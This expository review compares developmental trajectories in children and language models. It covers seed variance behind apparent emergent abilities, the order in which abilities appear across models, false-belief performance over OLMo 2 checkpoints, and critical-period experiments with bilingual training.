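Averaging can distort smooth curves too. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) cites an earlier finding that the average of many exponential curves tends to look like a power function. If each person forgets a fixed proportion of the list items they have left each day, but that proportion differs between people, the group will seem to forget a smaller proportion as time passes.

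Researchers can recover the jumps by lining up learners at the point where each first passed a criterion, then averaging their scores. Smith and Ell did this for people learning a rule for sorting striped patterns into two categories. Accuracy averaged 56% before the criterion and 97% after it, and most of the rise came between two neighbouring blocks of six trials. This method can exaggerate a jump because the block just before the criterion must contain a low score, or the learner would have passed earlier. To check for this, Smith and Ell simulated learners whose true accuracy they knew, and found almost no exaggeration at the accuracy levels people showed.

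Averages can also hide learning that is less sudden. Musfeld and Oberauer (2026), in *Revisiting Hebb*, studied two groups of about 300 people who had to remember many lists of letters or arrays of coloured squares, one of which recurred. Average memory for the repeated material improved steadily from the start. The researchers then estimated when each person began to learn it and how fast, allowing for people who never did. Learning typically started later than it appeared to from the average and then progressed faster, though it still took more than one repetition.

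### How single models create a jump

Suppose researchers train many models at each of four sizes, varying only the random seed. A successful run scores 90 on a test and a failed one scores 5. Larger models succeed more often.

| Hypothetical size | Runs that succeed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 22 |
| Second | 40% | 39 |
| Third | 60% | 56 |
| Largest | 80% | 73 |

The average rises by 17 points at every step. If the researchers run each size only once, about 54% of the time they will get one clean jump at the second, third or fourth size, with failure at every smaller size and success from that size up. About 39% of the time, a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. Otherwise, all four will succeed or all four will fail. None of these results would show that success simply became more likely with size.

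### Criteria for a true transition

Psychologists who think that some development really is discontinuous need evidence that gradual growth would not produce. In 1992, Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar took a set of criteria from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how smooth changes in conditions can make a system jump between stable states. van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, applied them to conservation. In their model, a child's stable levels of performance *X* are solutions of

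*X*³ − *aX* − *b* = 0

where *a* and *b* are conditions that change smoothly. If *a* is zero or negative, there is always one solution, and *X* changes without jumping. If *a* is 3, there are three solutions whenever *b* is between −2 and 2, but the middle one is unstable, so the child can only be in the low state or the high one. As *b* rises from −3, *X* creeps up to −1, then jumps to 2 when *b* reaches 2. If *b* then falls, the child stays in the high state until *b* reaches −2. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis.

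The conditions in the conservation model are the child's cognitive capacity and how misleading the task looks. When both are high, they conflict, and two states are possible. The theory gives eight signs of a transition between them.

| Criterion | What researchers would observe |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump | The score goes from low to high at once |
| Bimodality | Scores form two clusters |
| Inaccessibility | Few or no scores fall between the clusters |
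| Hysteresis | The switch back comes at a different point from the switch forward |
| Divergence | Children who start out almost the same end up far apart |
| Anomalous variance | Answers become erratic around the transition |
| Divergence of linear response | Small disturbances cause large swings |
| Critical slowing down | Performance takes longer to settle after a disturbance |

van der Maas and Molenaar regard a sudden jump and two clusters as necessary but not sufficient, because fast continuous growth can produce both. They consider the other six more decisive, and advise researchers to look for as many as possible.

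### Evidence from children

Van der Maas and Molenaar looked for sudden jumps by testing 101 children, aged 6 to 10, on conservation of liquid, using computers in four classrooms, in 11 sessions over seven months. Thirty-one children used both the wrong strategy and the right one at some point. Of these, 24 improved sharply between two sessions, within about three weeks, and one child switched during a mid-session pause of about 30 seconds.

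When the researchers lined up the 24 records by the moment of the jump, a single step fitted them better than a complicated smooth curve. But they had picked these records for their sharp rise, which weakens this evidence for a sudden jump. They acknowledged that very fast continuous growth could also explain the data. They also tested for hysteresis by having an experimenter roll clay into a longer and longer sausage and then shorten it again, but the result was inconclusive.

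More evidence came from the balance-scale task, in which children see a beam with weights on both sides and say which side will go down. Younger children usually compare only the number of weights, while older ones also consider the distance from the pivot when the weights are equal. Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, gave the task to 314 children aged 6 to 10. They found four of the five criteria they tested for, including two clusters and hysteresis, and concluded that the change was discontinuous.

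Schapiro and McClelland made the main objection in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (2009), pointing out that few children showed the most telling patterns. Only seven children showed hysteresis as the difference in distance grew from question to question and then shrank again. Another 26 began to use distance and never stopped, which counted as a sudden jump, but nine children showed the same pattern when only the shade of the weights changed. Of the children who began by considering only weight and improved during the session, 57% ended with scores between the two rules.

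Schapiro and McClelland also trained a small neural network that learns through many slight adjustments, and it met the same four criteria. In 1,680 simulated test sessions, it showed hysteresis 34 times and a sudden jump 87 times. An earlier version had shown neither, and Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar had already applied the catastrophe criteria to that kind of network in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* (1996). Schapiro and McClelland added random noise and let the network's attention to distance shift during the test. The match shows that the four criteria can't rule out gradual learning, but it isn't a successful prediction, because these changes were meant to account for the children's results. A few children made larger jumps than the network usually did, and Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may change abruptly.

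Two clusters of scores are especially weak evidence of a sudden change when the children tested vary in age. If every child moves smoothly through the middle scores in a few months, a researcher who tests children aged 6 to 10 on one day will find few with middle scores.

### Hundreds of models of the same size

Researchers can avoid the problem of mixed ages by training many language models of the same size for the same number of steps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* did this with two simple tasks, using 250 seeds per size for counting and 200 for addition. The counting models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on producing sequences of 60. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers.

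At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer problems well and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common score on addition jumped, while the average rose much more smoothly. The most common score jumped because it belongs to whichever cluster is larger. If the share of successful runs goes from 45% to 55%, the most common score can jump from near zero to near the top, although only one run in ten has moved to the other cluster. The share of addition runs with more than 20% accuracy also rose gradually for the most part, as did the average score of those runs.

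The researchers then drew curves in the usual way, using one model of each size and the same seed number for every model. For counting, the curve jumped sharply with seed 93 but was almost straight with seed 205. Neither curve follows an individual, because the same seed number produces unrelated starting parameters in models of different sizes.

There was also one abrupt change. The smallest models never managed the longer additions, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, or at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. The researchers interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs didn't succeed until the models were larger, so someone testing one model per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

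Larger models can also be less likely to succeed. In counting, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the models became wider, because fewer runs succeeded at the intermediate widths. The successful runs kept getting better as width increased.

### Partly reset copies of a larger model

Training hundreds of large models would cost far too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They made 80 such copies for each of several training mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, and trained all the parameters of every copy.

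| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Scores of the 80 copies on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a copy near zero was not giving valid answers. "Success" here mainly means that a copy had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question. Copies well above 25% had also recovered some knowledge, but the clusters do not show that some copies knew the material and others did not.

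When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, all copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored around 25% or above. The researchers attribute this to the model's larger size, but they also trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller model for two, so the extra training may explain some of the difference.

The clusters also appeared without pass/fail scoring. When the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, the copies trained on 10% MMLU questions still formed separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). At 5%, copies that all had near-zero accuracy still formed clusters by loss. Loss on the training text formed only one smooth cluster. For addition, the researchers used the highest loss on any token in an answer, which also produced clusters. This measure has no pass mark, but one bad token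 can still outweigh many good ones.

A third experiment showed that a model can fail because it has learned a different rule. The researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the rule of moving the main verb's auxiliary and the rule of moving whichever auxiliary comes first. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the first rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Models with three layers scored around 70% on such sentences and applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Even the average across runs jumped, from near zero to about 80%, once a tenth of the other training sentences had a structure that favoured the correct rule.

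### What this changes in the dispute over emergence

These results complicate the claim that an ability switches on at a certain size. In the addition experiment, some models succeeded at sizes where most failed, so the size at which a single series jumps may depend more on luck than on capacity. The results also complicate the reply that apparent jumps come from the scoring. The clusters stayed separate under a graded score, so a researcher with one run per size could still see a jump. To forecast what a larger model will do, developers would have to estimate both the chance that a run succeeds and how well successful runs perform.

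How far this applies to full-sized language models is uncertain. Counting and addition are toy tasks, and the researchers trained those models on nothing else. The Qwen copies shared one pretraining run and kept most of its results, so they are more like one adult relearning a skill 80 times than 80 children learning it for the first time. Fresh pretraining runs might differ more, because all the weights would start from random numbers, or less, because the models would train on far more varied text. The clusters also describe models only at the end of training, so they can't show whether any one model acquired its ability suddenly.

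### Fifty full pretraining runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied fresh runs. They trained 45 new Pythia models and added five existing ones, which gave them ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

Runs of the same size mostly had similar accuracy throughout training. Models of every size began to beat chance at around step 1,000, whatever the seed, so one run is probably a fair guide to when these broad early skills appear. To find unusual runs, van der Wal and colleagues looked for final scores more than two standard deviations from the average for that size, on four benchmarks where all the models beat chance. Only two of the 50 runs had such scores. Both were runs of the 410-million-parameter model, and their loss had spiked during training.

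This check would not detect runs that split into two equal clusters. If five runs scored 20 and five scored 80, the average would be 50 and every run would be about one standard deviation from it, so none would count as unusual. The narrow spread of scores is better evidence that no such split occurred on these benchmarks.

Runs with similar scores can still answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when all answers match. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test where two models would agree a quarter of the time by chance, this means they gave the same answer to about 63% of the questions. A researcher could therefore trust one run's average much more than its result on a particular question.

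The stability of these runs is compatible with the clusters reported in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which also found that ordinary training loss varied little between seeds. On several harder benchmarks, every PolyPythias model scored no better than chance, so those benchmarks couldn't reveal differences in ability between seeds. The abilities usually called emergent appeared in much larger models, so the 50 runs can't show whether they depend on the seed.

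### What one released model per size can support

One model with an ability is enough to show that the ability is possible at that size with that training, but one smaller model's failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is impossible at the smaller size. If one in ten training runs at the smaller size would succeed, a single run has a 90% chance of failing, and ten runs have a 35% chance of all failing. Researchers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. So OpenAI's results for GPT-3 show that its 13-billion-parameter model could do some arithmetic that the smaller models could not, but they don't show that another model with half as many parameters would have failed.

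A series is more convincing when several neighbouring sizes agree. Suppose size made no difference and each of the eight Pythia models had an even chance of success. The chance of a clean split, with all the failures at smaller sizes and all the successes at larger ones, would be 7 in 256, or about 3%. Such a split is therefore good evidence that size, or something that varies with it, matters, but poor evidence of an exact threshold, because a gradually rising chance of success would often produce one too.

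When researchers can't afford to repeat a large run, they can train smaller models with several random seeds and report every score, not just the average. If the scores form one narrow cluster, a single larger model is more likely to be typical of its size, although scores may split into two clusters only above a certain size. If the smaller models' scores form two clusters, researchers should report how many runs succeeded and should not treat one larger model's success or failure as typical of its size.

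## The order in which abilities appear

When an ability appears in training depends on the model's size, its training text, the format of the questions and sometimes its random seed. The order in which abilities appear may depend less on these factors. For example, if one model takes twice as long as another to learn every ability, its abilities appear later but in the same order.

### Why order can hold when timing does not

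Suppose that the onset *t* of ability *i* in model *m* is

*t*(*i*, *m*) = *s*(*m*) × *d*(*i*)

where *d* is how hard the ability is to learn and *s* is how slowly the model learns. Every model then acquires the abilities in order of *d*, however much the values of *s* differ. Researchers also don't need a common unit of age to compare orders. Nobody can convert training tokens into months of childhood, but a researcher can still check whether models and children both master questions before relative clauses.

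The equation fails when a change in training affects some abilities more than others. Adding maths to the training text should help a model learn arithmetic faster more than it helps with French, so arithmetic might appear before translation. Researchers therefore have to test whether abilities appear in the same order across models.

A fixed order would be useful even if we could not explain it. If every known model learned to form plurals before it learned to translate, a model that could translate but not form plurals would be worth investigating. But the order would not show that forming plurals helps with translation, just as children getting teeth before they learn to read does not show that teeth help with reading.

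### A similar order in ten models

The broadest test so far is *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, in which Emmy Liu and colleagues gave 91 small tasks to checkpoints of ten models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a string of letters, naming a country's capital or turning "run" into "running". The other 38 were composites that chained simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers dated each task's onset to the first checkpoint that got 80% of the answers right.

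They then compared the order of onsets in each of the 45 possible pairs of models, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*D*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of tasks and *D* is the difference between a task's places in the two orders. Identical orders give 1. With five tasks, swapping two neighbours lowers ρ to 0.9, and moving the first task to last place lowers it to 0.

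The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81. Copying appeared early, as did working out what a simple pronoun refers to. Switching between capital and small letters came next, then forms such as plurals, then translation. Harder reasoning and many of the composites appeared late or not at all.

Abilities appeared in a similar order even when the training data differed considerably. The orders for Amber and Crystal, two models of the same size from one project, had a correlation of 0.87, although Amber's data was mainly ordinary language and Crystal's was geared towards code. Size seems to have mattered more. The order for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was closer to that of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model (0.92) than to that of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model (0.72).

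Some of this agreement comes from models failing the same tasks, rather than learning tasks in the same order. Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last, which raises the correlation between two models that fail the same hard tasks. For example, models usually scored zero throughout training on composite tasks that involved spelling a word backwards.

### How the pass mark affects the order

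The researchers compared four criteria on 36 pairs of models. The agreement was much weaker when they used a relative pass mark, a fraction of each model's best score on the task.

| Pass mark | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% correct | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% correct at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
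| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Two invented learning curves show how this can happen. Both give the percentage of words that a model translates correctly.

| Tokens seen (billions) | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong model | 2% | 9% | 30% | 70% | 90% |

Suppose the pass mark is 80% of each model's own best score. On translation, the pass mark is 8% for the weak model, which reaches it by 100 billion tokens, and 72% for the strong model, which reaches it only at 800 billion. If both models learn plurals at 200 billion tokens, the weak model seems to learn translation before plurals and the strong model seems to learn it afterwards, even though the two were equally bad at translation up to 100 billion tokens. With a fixed pass mark of 50%, both models learn plurals first, and the weak model never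 learns to translate.

Liu and colleagues explain their own result in much the same way. A fixed pass mark is better for finding out when a model can do a task, but the order still depends on the test. If the researchers had chosen rarer words for the translation task, models would probably have passed it later, and it might have moved behind another task in the order.

It is also hard to tell from a fixed pass mark when learning began. Evanson and colleagues sorted the language skills their 48 GPT-2 models acquired into early, middle and late groups. In all three groups, 95% of the skills were already improving within the first 300 training steps. The models therefore did not have to finish learning one skill before starting the next, though the late skills improved more slowly.

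The order in which two abilities appear is even harder to interpret when they are measured on different scales. According to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, models learn the forms of words well before their meanings. The researchers tested form by checking whether a model gave "books" a higher probability than "book" after "I love". For meaning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of a word resembled its representation at the end of training. This measure is relative to the final model, and a representation can keep changing after the model has learned to use the word. The representations levelled off after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 trillion in OLMo 3, both about a third of the way through training, so the measure may depend partly on the length of the training run.

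### Orders built into the tasks

Some abilities could hardly appear in any other order. Multiplying whole numbers means adding the same number repeatedly, so a child who can multiply must be able to add. Brainerd called this a measurement sequence, in which each skill consists of the previous one plus something new. Brainerd argued that if a child passed a multiplication test but failed an addition test, at least one of the tests would have to be wrong. Perhaps the addition test was confusing, or the child had memorised the multiplication tables.

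Brainerd argued against the idea that an unchanging order is evidence of stages. In 1956, Tanner had called such an order a powerful argument for mental stages with a basis in the nervous system. Brainerd replied that people everywhere learn to multiply before learning calculus, although nobody thinks that the maturing brain dictates this. In many of Piaget's sequences, the later skill also requires the earlier one. For example, children can't remember that two rows of counters match one to one unless they can first match them. Psychologists still have to explain how children learn each skill, but they don't need a theory of stages to explain the order.

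The objection clearly applies to the composite tasks, since "RUNNING" requires both the right ending and capital letters. But the models did not always follow the expected order. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 it appeared before one component, and in three it appeared before both.

The tests themselves could have produced these 22 inversions, as Brainerd would have suspected. The three strongest all involved giving a first letter. Liu and colleagues' example of the simple version uses a whole sentence, while the composites use single words, so the simple task may have been harder in that respect. A model may also solve the composite without going through its components. For example, it may have seen "RUNNING" in capitals often enough to produce it directly. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Khandelwal and Pavlick, who found that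 models solve some composed tasks in steps and others directly.

Either way, the inversions show that the task design did not guarantee the order of the results. The 54 successes are therefore some evidence that models tend to learn parts before wholes, but those successes include ties and presumably composites that a model never learned.

The researchers found better evidence that combining skills takes extra learning. They predicted each composite task's learning curve from the curves of other tasks that the model represented in a similar way. Their predictions were off by about 11 percentage points on average when they could use both simple tasks and other composites, and by 24 points when they could use only simple tasks.

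Comparing tasks that don't contain one another answers Brainerd's objection more directly. The correlations include tasks such as naming a capital city and forming a plural, neither of which is part of the other, so containment can't explain all of the agreement between models. It may explain some of it, even among the tasks classed as simple, since a three-step sum, for example, contains several one-step sums. Recalculating the correlations with only unrelated tasks would show how much agreement remains. Even then, models might learn some tasks first because text contains more examples of them.

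### Shared phases and the statistics of language

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked for a common order in how models learn to predict words, which is more basic than performing tasks. They measured the probabilities that 1,418 checkpoints assigned to words in ordinary English sentences. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and used either the transformer architecture, which most language models use, or one of two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV.

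The researchers tried to predict these probabilities from three simple quantities. The first was how common the word is. The second was how often it follows the four words before it. The third was how similar its meaning is to that of the words around it. All the models went through the same three phases:

1. Their predictions came to depend heavily on how common each word is.
2. The influence of word frequency fell, and that of the preceding four words rose.
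3. Both influences changed more slowly and began to level off.

The timing varied much more than the order. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but in a set of GPT-2 models, the larger models went through them later.

Together, the three quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions. This share peaked in the first phase, when a model has learned little beyond which words are common, and then fell sharply, though it stayed above half even in the largest models. The unexplained part probably contains most of the more interesting abilities, since the larger models also began to do better on benchmarks as the simple quantities explained less.

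To test whether the order in which abilities appear depends on architecture, Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 models, six each of transformers, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same sequence. From step 80 onwards, the models' predictions had correlations of at least 0.93 with one another, regardless of architecture. The order is therefore unlikely to come from anything peculiar to transformers, although the Mamba and RWKV models were small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. The researchers suggest that the main cause may be the task of predicting the next word.

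The statistics of language could produce much the same order in almost any learner. A common word may occur thousands of times in a million words of text, while most sequences of five words occur once or not at all. Learning word frequencies therefore takes far less text than learning which longer sequences are likely. A program that only counts word sequences, and falls back on shorter ones when it hasn't seen a longer one, would rely mainly on word frequency at first and on longer sequences later, even with no neural network or gradual adjustment.

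A skill could also seem to appear late because the test uses a different kind of text from the model's training data. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026), researchers trained GPT-2 models on different kinds of English, including speech to children, and tested whether they preferred the right verb in a sentence. The models were highly accurate only when the test sentences came from the same kind of text as their training data.

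### Grammar, situations and beliefs

Two research teams have used checkpoints of OLMo 2 to find out what comes before success at false-belief tasks. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the models the same 192 passages that Rivière and colleagues used, after checking that the passages were not in the training data.

Grammar came first by a wide margin. Within 25 billion training tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model scored over 80% on BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. It needed at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance on the false-belief passages. The pass mark for false belief was lower than the one for grammar, so the difference in pass marks cannot explain why false belief came later.

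*CxMP* (2026) found a similar delay for another aspect of meaning. It used pairs of sentences to test whether OLMo 2 models understood what a sentence pattern implies, such as movement in "She sneezed the napkin off the table". Grammar scores rose early in training, while scores on these meanings kept improving gradually from about 10 billion tokens until the final stage.

Rivière and colleagues describe the onset of false-belief success as late, although 300 billion tokens is early in a run of about 4 trillion. They spaced their checkpoints logarithmically, so they tested fewer towards the end of training. Some of the most striking changes in the 13-billion-parameter model, their main focus, came near the end.

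They also asked this model about the facts of each story, such as where the object was at the end. Its answers about locations improved earlier than its answers about beliefs and were generally more accurate. This is expected if the model works out beliefs from the events of the story. But keeping track of the object is arguably part of the false-belief task, so the order resembles one of Brainerd's measurement sequences and is weak evidence of understanding on its own.

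Other answers were hard to reconcile with a coherent picture of the story. The character who moves the object knows where it is, yet the model favoured the old place when asked where this character "thinks" it is. The model also tended towards the old place when the other character held the false belief. It could usually name the character who moved the object, but it tended to give the same name when asked who first put it down. In principle, working out what each character believes requires knowing what each one did. If the model can answer the harder question about beliefs without that knowledge, it is probably using some other method.

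### When one score rises as another falls

Late in pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter model suddenly got better at false-belief passages that did not contain "thinks". At the same time, it got worse at true-belief passages that did. A stronger tendency to choose the object's old location could explain both changes, because that answer is right only when the character has not seen the object move.

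Accuracy figures from Kouwenhoven and colleagues can distinguish this tendency from any sensitivity to what the character saw. The table converts the figures from the end of pretraining into the percentage of passages on which each model chose the old place.

| OLMo 2 model | Missed move, no "thinks" | Saw move, no "thinks" | Missed move, "thinks" | Saw move, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25 | 23 | 29 | 25 |
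| 7B | 4 | 0 | 56 | 31 |
| 13B | 54 | 10 | 94 | 81 |
| 32B | 83 | 25 | 98 | 65 |

With the word "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model correctly chose the old place on 94% of false-belief passages. But it also chose the old place on 81% of the passages where the character had watched the move, so its answers depended far more on the word "thinks" than on what the character saw. Without that word, the difference between the two kinds of passage rose from 13 points to 44.

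The larger models take more account of what the character saw, so a bias towards the old place does not fully explain their answers. Averaged over both wordings, the difference in results between characters who missed the move and those who saw it rises from 3 points in the smallest model to about 46 in the largest. Since each size is a separately trained model, this doesn't show that any one of them became more sensitive during training to what the character saw.

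Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from ordinary usage. People tend to say that Alex "thinks" the keys are in the hall when they may be somewhere else, and that Alex "knows" it when they are there. To test this explanation, they calculated how the internal activity of a post-trained 7-billion-parameter model differed between passages with and without "thinks". Adding this difference to the model's activity on passages without the word improved its answers about false beliefs and worsened its answers about true ones, as they had expected.

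The order in which these abilities seem to appear depends on which passages a researcher counts. Young children generally find true beliefs easier than false ones. The two larger OLMo 2 models did better on false beliefs when the passage contained "thinks", but counting only those passages would greatly overstate their understanding. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore also used a stricter score, which gave credit only if a model was right both with and without the word.

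### Training volume or training data

Rivière and colleagues' claim that false-belief success requires a large volume of text depends partly on comparing OLMo 2 with Pythia, and the two sets of models also learned from different text. The changes during OLMo 2's training do not depend on that comparison.

The timing within OLMo 2 offers some support for their claim. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 300 billion tokens, about as many as Pythia was trained on in total, so Pythia's training may have ended too soon. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its content, researchers could train a Pythia model on several trillion tokens of similar text, or train two otherwise identical models on equal amounts of data, one on Pythia's and the other on OLMo 2's.

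### Comparing models with children

Evanson and colleagues compared their 48 GPT-2 models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children. In 46 of the models, three skills appeared in the same order as in the children: simple sentences, then questions, then relative clauses, such as "the boy that I saw".

The 46 matches are good evidence that the models resemble one another, but much weaker evidence that they resemble children. If each model had learned the skills in a random order, 46 matches would be almost impossible. But the models differed only in their random seeds and tended to learn all their skills in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74. Three skills can come in six orders, so an order shared by all the models would have a one in six chance of matching the children's by luck.

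The children and the models were also assessed differently. A child counted as having learned a structure if it appeared in a sample of the child's everyday speech. These samples averaged 151 utterances, so a child could know a rare structure without using it in the sample. A model passed if it preferred the sentence with the right verb form at least 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

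On the hardest sentences, the models did no better than chance when another noun near the verb suggested the wrong verb form, so they had probably used a shortcut to pass the test on relative clauses. When the researchers instead dated each skill to the point where a model reached 90% of its final accuracy, a skill tested with simple sentences was among the last to appear.

Word learning allows a comparison with many more items. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested whether the order in which models learn words helps predict the age at which children learn them. The baseline predictions used how common each word is, how concrete its meaning is and its part of speech. Adding the models' order did not improve these predictions by the standard the researchers had set in advance. Models and children may still both learn common words early, but the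 baseline predictions already accounted for how common each word is.

Even a perfect match would not show that models and children learn in the same way. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted an equation to repeated vocabulary reports on 1,841 children. In simplified form, the age *A* at which half of children say a word is

*A* = *a*₀ × e^((*δ* − *c*)/*κ*)

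where *δ* is the word's difficulty and *a*₀ and *c* are constants. If *κ* is 1, the same amount of exposure to language counts equally at every age. If *κ* is higher, later exposure counts for more. Whatever positive value *κ* has, children learn the easier words first.

Frank estimated *κ* to be between 10.6 and 13.3 for children, and about 1 for GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children. If two words differ in difficulty by 1, the harder one takes 2.7 times as long to learn when *κ* is 1, but only about 1.1 times as long when *κ* is 12. Two learners could therefore acquire every word in the same order even if only one got better at learning words. The estimate for children comes from fitting the equation to parents' reports, so it does not show why children learn more from later experience. Possible reasons include faster recognition of speech and the use of familiar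 words to work out new ones.

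## From observed growth to causes and forecasts

A daily record of a child's vocabulary could show when word learning speeds up, but not why. As children get older, they hear more speech, recognise words faster and remember more, and any of these changes might be responsible. Testing a model's checkpoints has the same limitation. During a training run, the model sees more text while its learning rate falls and its other abilities improve. If its arithmetic starts to improve soon after its reading does, better reading may have helped, or both may depend separately on the amount of text. Testing more checkpoints would date the two changes more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

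### Same curve, different learning

Quite different kinds of learning can produce the same curve. Suppose two learners practise the same 1,000 questions. One memorises answers, and on each pass through the questions it has a 5% chance of memorising any answer it does not yet know. The other gradually masters a general method, at a rate that happens to give the same average score. After *n* passes, that score is

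1 − 0.95ⁿ

or about 51% after 14 passes and 90% after 45. The two curves are identical, but if a researcher swapped in 1,000 new questions, the first learner would have to guess and the second would do about as well as before.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a match between a model's learning curve and a child's is correlational and does not establish that the two change in the same way. Language models learn to predict tokens from a fixed body of text, while children learn by interacting with people and objects as their brains mature.

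The match also depends on what Shah and colleagues call a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which model output corresponds to which human measurement. For example, researchers often assume that the lower the probability a model assigns to a word, the longer people take to read it. A close fit under one assumption may disappear under another. A good average fit can also mislead if the model fails in the one condition the original experiment was designed to test.

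Comparing curves is still a useful first step, because a theory that predicts the wrong curve is probably wrong. But Shah and colleagues want researchers to support claims about how development works by changing the training, the order of the data or the model's design, and checking whether the trajectory changes as the theory predicts.

### Experiments that are impossible with children

Psychologists can randomly assign children to different lessons and compare the groups' averages. They cannot find out how the same child would have turned out under each set of lessons, because each child grows up only once. Even identical twins have had different experiences by the time a study begins.

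Model researchers can copy a checkpoint and train the copies differently, as Walsh and colleagues did with OLMo 2. The copies start with identical parameters, so any later difference comes from the treatment or from chance in the rest of training. Researchers can estimate the effect of chance by training several copies each way. They can also repeat only the last part of a run from a late checkpoint with one factor changed, as Biderman and colleagues did in the pronoun experiment. Or they can start again from random parameters and train on the same text in a different order.

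Changing only one factor is hard. If a researcher adds maths to the training text but keeps the total number of tokens the same, they have to remove other text, so the experiment compares two mixtures and doesn't isolate the effect of the added maths. The result may also depend on when in training the copies start to receive different text. Extra maths might help a model that already does well at reading comprehension but do little for one that doesn't.

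### Critical periods for language

Research on second languages shows what this kind of control can add. People who start learning a second language after early childhood usually end up less proficient than those who start earlier. These later learners are also much less likely to forget their first language if they stop hearing it, whereas children can lose theirs almost completely. One study found that adults who had been adopted from Korea by French families as children no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

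Psychologists call the early years a critical period for learning language, but they disagree about its cause. The brain may become less adaptable as it matures, or learning a first language may make the brain harder to change. These explanations are hard to separate in studies of people, because someone who starts English at 20 has both an older brain and 20 years' experience of another language.

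Language models gain experience without maturing, so Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, could use them to test the claim that successful learning inevitably produces a critical period. They trained two kinds of model from scratch. GPT-2 learns to predict the next word, and RoBERTa learns to fill in missing words. The main experiments paired English with German or Finnish, usually with six passes through 600 million tokens of each language. The table shows the training schedules for models with German as the first language.

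| Schedule | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| One language | English | Different English text |
| Both from the start | German and English, alternating | The same |
| Late English | German | English |
| Late English, German continues | German | German and English, alternating |
| Late English, less adaptable model | German | English, with a penalty for changing what the model learned from German |

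The penalty in the last schedule comes from a technique called elastic weight consolidation. In the second stage, the model minimises

loss on English + *λ* × penalty

where the penalty grows as the parameters that matter for German move away from their earlier values. A higher *λ* makes the model less adaptable.

In the main experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues, models that learned both languages from the start became slightly worse at English than those that started it late. If models had a critical period, they should have become better. Models trained only on English did best. When the researchers extended the training to 48 passes per language, the two bilingual schedules gave similar results.

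To study forgetting, the researchers trained models on English first. When training switched entirely to German or Finnish, the models quickly forgot almost all their English. Continuing to train on English as well prevented the loss, but adults who emigrate usually keep their first language without such practice. Even after first training on German or Finnish for 48 passes through the data, models lost much of that language when training switched to English.

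With the penalty, the models behaved more like people. They kept more of their first language and learned the second much less well. This shows that reduced adaptability can produce both effects together. It isn't independent evidence that the brain works this way, because the penalty is designed to protect earlier learning and the researchers chose *λ* so that the models would end up about equally good at both languages.

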